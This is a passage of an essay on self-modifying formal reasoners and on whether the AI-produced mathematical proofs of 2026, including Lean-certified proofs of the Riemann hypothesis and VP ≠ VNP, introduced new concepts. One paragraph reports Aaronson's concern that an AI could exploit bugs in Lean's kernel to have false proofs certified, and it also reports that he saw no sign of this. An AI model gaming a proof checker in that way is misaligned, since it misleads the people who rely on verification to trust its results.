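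Ammon called his 1988 program "far from a general and complete system" in his sense. His design is also vague about how to choose among new ideas. He says that economical variations tend to survive, but gives no measure of economy.

### Wiggins's rules and a machine for design

Geraint Wiggins, who studies creativity in computers, proposed a more general framework in 2006. He built on the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring a space of ideas and transforming it. In *Can Machines Design?* (2018), Hein and Condat explain his framework and use it in their own design.

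In the framework, a creative system works within a universe of possible concepts and has three sets of rules, which specify which concepts are allowed, how the system searches for them, and how it evaluates them. An *interpreter* applies all three to the concepts found so far and returns new ones. For a mathematical reasoner, the axioms and rules of inference could specify what is allowed, a theorem prover could do the searching, and a measure of interestingness could evaluate the results. SHUNYATA's new proof methods changed only the search rules. Adding an axiom changes the rules for what is allowed, and adopting a new standard of success changes the rules for evaluation.

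Wiggins pointed out that a system can change its rules by the same kind of search, one level up, where it searches over sets of rules instead of concepts. This search needs its own rules for which changes are allowed, how to look for them, and which ones are better. A program can therefore transform its space of ideas with ordinary search methods. But the higher level's rules still have to come from somewhere, and adding another level raises the same question.

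Hein and Condat propose a *design Gödel machine*, based on the Gödel machine. Its lower level designs things such as software or vehicles, while its upper level looks for a proof that different rules would bring more reward. If it finds one, the machine adopts the new rules. The upper level can also rewrite itself, including the measure it uses to judge changes. People supply the initial axioms and reward measure.

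The axioms could include the knowledge that a car has a motor and wheels. The machine could test prototypes, in a simulation or in the real world, and use the results. But it could build only prototypes that its rules allow. To drop the requirement of wheels, it would first have to prove that doing so would be an improvement, and its axioms may not cover vehicles without wheels.

Hein and Condat have not built the machine or proved any theorems about it. They expect it to share the Gödel machine's limits, including the enormous amount of computation it would need for realistic problems.

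### Successors built from failed proofs

The Gödel machine doesn't adopt an improvement that it can't prove is one. In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) propose a machine that would use its failed proofs as material for its next system.

Such a machine reasons within one formal system until it makes little further progress, then considers successors. A successor must be consistent, contain enough arithmetic, and have axioms that a program can list. It must also be able to describe the old system's sentences and proofs, though it need not contain the old system or preserve the meaning of its sentences. The machine should adopt a successor only if it settles at least one sentence that the old system could neither prove nor disprove.

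The requirement that a new system be able to describe the old one is weak, because any system with enough arithmetic can describe the proofs of any other by numbering them. In the one construction they work out in detail, Hegelich and colleagues also require the new system to keep a translation of all the old axioms.

Suppose a program that reasons in ZFC tries to settle the sentence "the continuum hypothesis is true, and 2¹²⁷ − 1 is prime". It splits the sentence into two parts and runs out of time on both. The construction then yields four candidate systems, each with one new axiom. If ZFC is consistent, they turn out as follows:

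- **The continuum hypothesis:** consistent, and settles an undecidable question.
- **The negation of the continuum hypothesis:** also consistent, and settles the question the other way.
- **2¹²⁷ − 1 is prime:** adds nothing, because ZFC already proves it.
- **2¹²⁷ − 1 is not prime:** inconsistent.

Hegelich and colleagues prove that if the original sentence is undecidable, at least one of its parts is too. Otherwise the old system could settle every part, and therefore the whole sentence. So the candidates always include a useful pair. They also prove that no general procedure can pick out such a pair in advance, because it would have to determine what the old system can prove.

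The guarantee holds only if the original sentence is equivalent to a combination of the parts. Hegelich and colleagues say that any standard method of breaking down goals ensures this, but many proof searches work backward to a claim that is sufficient but not equivalent. For example, the continuum hypothesis would follow if every infinite set of points on a line were the same size as the set of whole numbers. A program might try to prove this claim and fail, but the claim is not undecidable, because Georg Cantor disproved it in the 19th century.

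### Who chooses, and when?

In this design, a *selection operator* narrows down the candidates but doesn't choose one, because Hegelich and colleagues reason that no proof in the old system could justify the choice. The formal model therefore gives no way to choose between the continuum hypothesis and its negation, which is the choice set theorists find hard.

Even in the narrowing step, the operator is meant to admit only consistent successors, which no program can do in general. A working version could discard a candidate after finding a contradiction, as Putnam's trial-and-error procedures do, but it could never guarantee that the remaining candidates were consistent.

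Hegelich and colleagues also specify when the machine should switch systems. They assume that each step of reasoning reduces the distance to a stable final state by at least a fixed factor. If each step halves the distance, it falls from 1 to below 0.01 in seven steps. Once the machine is close enough, it builds a successor. They prove that the machine keeps moving to new systems forever, assuming that a suitable successor is always available.

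A machine can't generally determine how close it is to finding a proof, because a failed search doesn't show whether one exists. A designer would probably have to set a time limit instead.

The machine is also supposed to revise its purposes. Hegelich and colleagues describe a purpose by the signals it makes meaningful, and require each new purpose to make meaningful some signals that no earlier purpose did. Combining a finite stock of basic purposes with "and", "or" and "not" yields only finitely many sets of signals, so the process would eventually stop. They rely on new vocabulary from successor systems to keep it going. The machine also needs a built-in directive to look for new purposes when the old ones stop leading to progress, so the designer still sets the initial standard.

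One proposal uses an idea from the philosopher Gotthard Günther to keep rival successor systems apart. Günther called a domain that ordinary two-valued logic can fully describe a *contexture*. A sentence can be true in one contexture and false in another without contradiction, and relating the two requires a third contexture. A machine could therefore explore ZFC with the continuum hypothesis and ZFC with its negation side by side. This is sensible, but it doesn't require a new logic. A program can store both systems as data and record what each one proves, and ordinary logic can describe both the systems and the record.

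### How much new information can a fixed program produce?

The main theorem of Hegelich and colleagues is about the history of a machine's formal systems, from the first to the *n*th. They assume that each new system adds some information that no program could compute from the history so far. Under this assumption, the history's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints it, grows at least in proportion to *n*.

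No fixed program without input can produce a history that satisfies the assumption. Anyone can reproduce the first *n* systems from the program's text and the number *n*, and writing down *n* takes at most about 2 log₂ *n* bits, so the complexity of the history grows only logarithmically. For example, if the program has 10,000 bits and each new system is supposed to add one irreducible bit, the assumption has to fail by about the 10,030th system, ignoring small constants.

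The proof is correct, but it relies heavily on the assumption, which doesn't follow from the requirements on successors. The theorem doesn't rule out a short program that starts with Peano arithmetic and keeps adding consistency axioms. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, this program meets the requirements, yet its first *n* systems contain hardly more information than the number *n*.

Irreducible information also need not be useful. Hegelich and colleagues show that their theorem still holds if the machine adds such information only at some steps, as long as the average rate stays positive. A machine that adds the results of coin tosses as axioms meets this weaker condition with probability 1.

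Hegelich and colleagues qualify the theorem by noting that a short program can print every possible history by running all programs in turns. Singling out one history from that output requires the missing information, and they regard this selection as the mark of open-ended intelligence. It is still unknown whether human mathematics satisfies their assumption, because nobody has measured how much irreducible information its successive systems contain.

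A finite group of fixed machines is itself a fixed machine, so the theorem still applies when several machines are connected. Hegelich and colleagues therefore add a shared external memory of unlimited size, which keeps the group from running out of states and repeating itself. But a Turing machine with an endless tape is subject to the same bound, so new irreducible information has to come from the surroundings rather than from the memory itself.

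A group can still help its members when they attend to different signals, because one machine can pass on distinctions that another could not have computed from its own history. Hegelich and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears when identical machines start from the same axioms, or when all the machines come to treat the same signals as meaningful. The researchers have not yet tested the design with working machines.

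## Have today's AI systems changed formalisms or worked within one?

Language models produced the mathematical results of 2026, and none of the designs for a reasoner that keeps building new systems played a part in them. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, after giving a model about 4,000 problems to try. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, and that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, a proof that Lean's kernel accepts. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved several even more famous statements.

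People posed the best-known of these problems long before AI systems worked on them, in terms that existing formal systems can express. The proofs could still have needed new definitions, axioms or rules. For the results with a Lean certificate, anyone can partly check mechanically whether they did.

### What a Lean certificate assumes

Lean's kernel checks proofs by checking types, as the logical framework LF does. Types belong to larger types called *universes*. The type of whole numbers belongs to the lowest universe of ordinary types, that universe belongs to the next one, and so on without end. No universe belongs to itself, which blocks paradoxes like Russell's.

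Lean's developers also supply three axioms that most mathematical proofs use:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets one treat related objects as the same. With congruence modulo 12 as the relation, 17 and 5 become one object.
- `Classical.choice` picks a member of any type that has one. Together with the other two axioms, it yields the law of excluded middle.

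Mario Carneiro worked out the strength of Lean's formal system in 2019. For every whole number *n*, Lean can construct a model of ZFC with *n* inaccessible cardinals, so it can prove that ZFC is consistent. Conversely, Lean is consistent if ZFC stays consistent when we add, for every *n*, the axiom that at least *n* such cardinals exist.

A language model that writes ordinary Lean is already working in a system stronger than ZFC, because people designed Lean that way. Much of the strength comes from Lean's universes, so a list of the axioms behind a theorem doesn't show how much of that strength the proof needs.

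### A new code for unique games

Suppose a problem has many variables, and each constraint links two of them so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, a program can find one quickly by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that even if some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard when there are enough possible values. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. OpenAI published a proof of this claim, known as the Unique Games Conjecture, on October 6.

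Researchers working on such problems often encode each value as a much longer string. For three values, the *long code* uses the eight strings from 000, 001, 010 through 111. The value 1 is encoded as the first bit of each string, 00001111. The value 2 is encoded as the second bits, 00110011, and 3 as the third bits, 01010101.

A *noise test* checks such an encoding by comparing only two of its entries. It picks a random string of bits, flips each bit with a small probability, and checks whether the entries for the original and altered strings are equal. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, a genuine encoding gives equal entries 99% of the time, because each entry depends on only one bit of its string. An encoding that records the majority of many bits, and so doesn't stand for any single value, gives equal entries only about 94% of the time.

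Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, looked at the paper on the night of its release. Aaronson (2026) quotes her text messages in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", using a recursive construction. The new code is neither the long code nor its more economical relative, the short code. She still thinks there may be a proof using a different code that she finds more natural.

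This is the best evidence so far that a model introduced a new mathematical object to solve a major problem, but it is a first impression of a paper that Moshkovitz couldn't read without help from an AI. The code is a definition, so it adds no theorems in the old language. Aaronson reports that the proof has a Lean certificate but doesn't list its axioms.

The paper also made an older concept, unique games, less necessary. Researchers had used the conjecture to derive the best possible hardness results for many other problems, such as splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the parts. According to Moshkovitz, the paper proves the main hardness results without using unique games.

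### Matrix multiplication and the permanent

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later work brought it to about 2.37. On October 6 OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, which Aaronson describes as completely different in approach from the earlier ones. His description could mean that the method uses new concepts or that it uses old ones in an unexpected way.

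On November 24 OpenAI proved that no method has a lower exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. He had never expected a proof that it was above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. He doesn't say whether either bound has its own Lean certificate.

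Another November result concerns the *permanent* of a matrix. For a matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both formulas have many more products, and the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The signs allow shortcuts, so a program can compute the determinant of a matrix with *n* rows and *n* columns using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a fixed power of *n*. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, which complexity theorists write as VP ≠ VNP.

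Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof on November 23. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant *c*. OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form, with the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power *n*ᵏ, which equals exp(*k* log *n*), but they are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses.

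Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports from a first look that both proofs use an elaborate compression step and finish with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field and the one behind Post's construction and Gödel's theorem. Ketan Mulmuley had started a research program, Geometric Complexity Theory, which built a new theory to attack a closely related question by translating it into algebraic geometry and the study of symmetry, but the AI proofs don't use it. Both proofs come with Lean code, though Aaronson doesn't list the axioms.

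### Seventeen million lines about the primes

The Riemann hypothesis states that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper.

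The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis uses no new axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had Lean list the axioms behind the proof's five main theorems, and it listed only the three standard ones. None of the proof's 175,187 files declares an axiom. The first theorem is exactly the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib.

On the day of the release, Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that bugs in Lean's kernel had allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that the soundness of its type theory was uncertain. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws, but saw no sign that one had. Several AI results had been withdrawn by then, all of them without Lean certificates.

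The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, addresses both worries. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any such guarantee for Lean's full logic must assume something Lean can't prove, just as Davis and Myreen needed a stronger logic to verify Milawa.

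Older versions of these two checkers declined the proof because it contains a *reflexive inductive type*, a kind of definition they didn't support. Such a type lets one build an object from infinitely many earlier objects of the same type, like a tree with infinitely many branches at one point. Lean's rules already allowed such types, so the proof stayed within Lean's formal system. A newer version of con-leche accepted everything in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

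That run covered 1,468,418 declarations, such as definitions and theorems. Stating the five theorems takes only 51,692. Most of the rest belong to the proof, but even a large number of declarations may contain no new concept. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as writing on the first day that the proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". That would make it an enormous combination of known theories. Much of this material may be unnecessary, because a team at Anthropic soon rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly a 58th of the original length.

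The proof also settles Koellner's example of how hard it can be to know that a system is consistent, which was Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. That system is consistent because the hypothesis is true, and nobody had to adopt the hypothesis as an axiom to find this out. Feferman's advice to try harder before adding axioms was right in this case, though the proof doesn't show whether Peano arithmetic alone would have been enough to prove the hypothesis.

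### Do the models only recombine known ideas?

In August 2026 the security researcher Bruce Schneier posted the essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* on his site. It divides AI's mathematical results into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had tried to prove. The others apply known techniques to problems where experts hadn't thought of using them. The essay calls all of them relatively low-hanging fruit. It argues that AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, but predicts that it will, probably "sooner rather than later".

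Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar remark that month about Astra, the company's next model, writing that it "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures" (quoted in Alberto, 2026).

The later results don't support the emphasis on counterexamples. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results in October (21%) were counterexamples, and Leech and colleagues describe most of the 372 as general proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved.

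The claim about known techniques has more support. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a *manifold* (a smooth space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding the trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls these solutions deeply creative.

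Sauer's trick and the first AI disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, from May 2026, are translations in a loose sense, since each moves a problem into another theory. The conjecture limits how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in the plane, and the model refuted it with algebraic number theory. In both cases people had built the theories, and the model found that they applied somewhere new. In the examples from earlier decades, Amarel, Beltrami and Klein found the translations themselves, so this is a real change in what machines do.

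On public evidence, the August essay is still right that no AI has built a new framework. The code for unique games is a new object, but it was used in one proof and is not a theory. The lack of a new framework no longer supports the essay's inference that the problems were easy, because VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis were among the hardest open problems in mathematics. What people have read of the proofs so far suggests that models can solve such problems mainly with existing ideas.

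It is harder to say whether models *could* build a theory, because few people have asked them to. Quanta Magazine reports that almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt to settle a problem. Alpöge used his own expertise in repeated attempts with Claude, but he too was looking for one particular proof. Counting solved problems is also a poor way to detect new theories, since the count includes only problems people could already state.

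*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) offers some indirect evidence by comparing which earlier results AI and human proofs cite. It finds that AI proofs tend to build long chains from basic tools where people cite a later, more established result. This difference is more likely for theorems with more complex proofs. A good theory turns long arguments into results that others can reuse, so the finding suggests that models rely on such results less than people do. Aryal's finding that AI proofs reuse their own intermediate steps less efficiently suggests the same.

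Citations in repeated AI proofs were also nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in human proofs, even across different models. This may partly explain why Anthropic and OpenAI arrived at similar proofs of VP ≠ VNP. If so, two companies' models are less independent than two human mathematicians would be, and a large group of models may explore fewer concepts than you would expect from their number.

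The verdict on the 2026 proofs may also be premature. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts Abel's proof about fifth-degree equations, which mathematicians have largely forgotten, with Galois's framework for the same subject, which transformed algebra. But Galois died in 1832, and his main work on equations was not published until 1846. Anyone who judged it in its first few weeks would have missed its importance.

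### Training a model on the past

A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before a conceptual change and see whether it makes the change itself. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested trying this with general relativity. In mathematics, one could end the training data in 1825, just after Abel's proof, and ask the model which equations can be solved with roots. Galois later answered this question by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions, which led to the modern concept of a group.

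If the examiners looked only for something like a group, they would repeat the weakness of FERMAT's textbook list and give no credit for a different concept that works equally well. It would be better to score the answer. For example, the model could state a general criterion for which equations can be solved by radicals, and the examiners could apply it to *x*⁵ − 2 = 0, which can be, and *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0, which can't.

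A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1825 than current models train on, so the model would probably reason worse about everything. The researchers could train a second model on an equally small sample of modern text that leaves out group theory, and compare the two on ordinary problems. A success would be suspect if modern footnotes or wrongly dated scans got into the training data, since even a few pages of later algebra could reveal the concept.

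The 2026 proofs solved problems that nobody had solved before, so there were no solutions to leak. But the proofs aren't a clear test of conceptual change, because it was unclear in advance whether the problems required it.

### The first proof and the right proof

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes solving a problem as the first stage of a longer process. Mathematicians then verify the solution, explain it, and absorb it into their own work. In the last and slowest stage, which he calls *canonicalization*, they restate the result in its natural generality, give it "its right proof rather than its first proof", and connect it to neighboring results. He considers this the most valuable stage and the one where AI tools can help least. The tools also depend on it, because they learned from theories that people had already canonicalized.

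AI sped up some of this work after the Riemann proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes what followed within ten days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, produced the shortened version. Michael Rubinstein had several models write a 265-page exposition. The company Axiom extended the method to related functions for whole families of number systems, though its extension so far assumes three published theorems.

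A shorter proof doesn't necessarily explain why a theorem is true. A kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones, and 300,000 correct steps can explain as little as 17 million. On about November 24, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard told *The Register* that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge takes the argument's difficulty as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the subject. If he is right, the proof provides material for finding them, and the new definitions may come from people, models, or both.

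The unit-distance conjecture is a small example of a second proof improving on the first in one respect. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture using advanced number theory. Alpöge later disproved a slightly weaker version in one page, using only elementary tools. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a Lean formalization of Alpöge's disproof, depends on the same three axioms as the Riemann proof.

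The most visible change in 2026 was one that people made to the standard of success. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's Riemann proof within a day, before anyone had understood it. Tao had argued a few months earlier that mathematicians should regard a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. By his standard, the proof was incomplete when the communities certified it.

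Readability alone doesn't protect against errors either. In the same week, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument turned out to depend on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.
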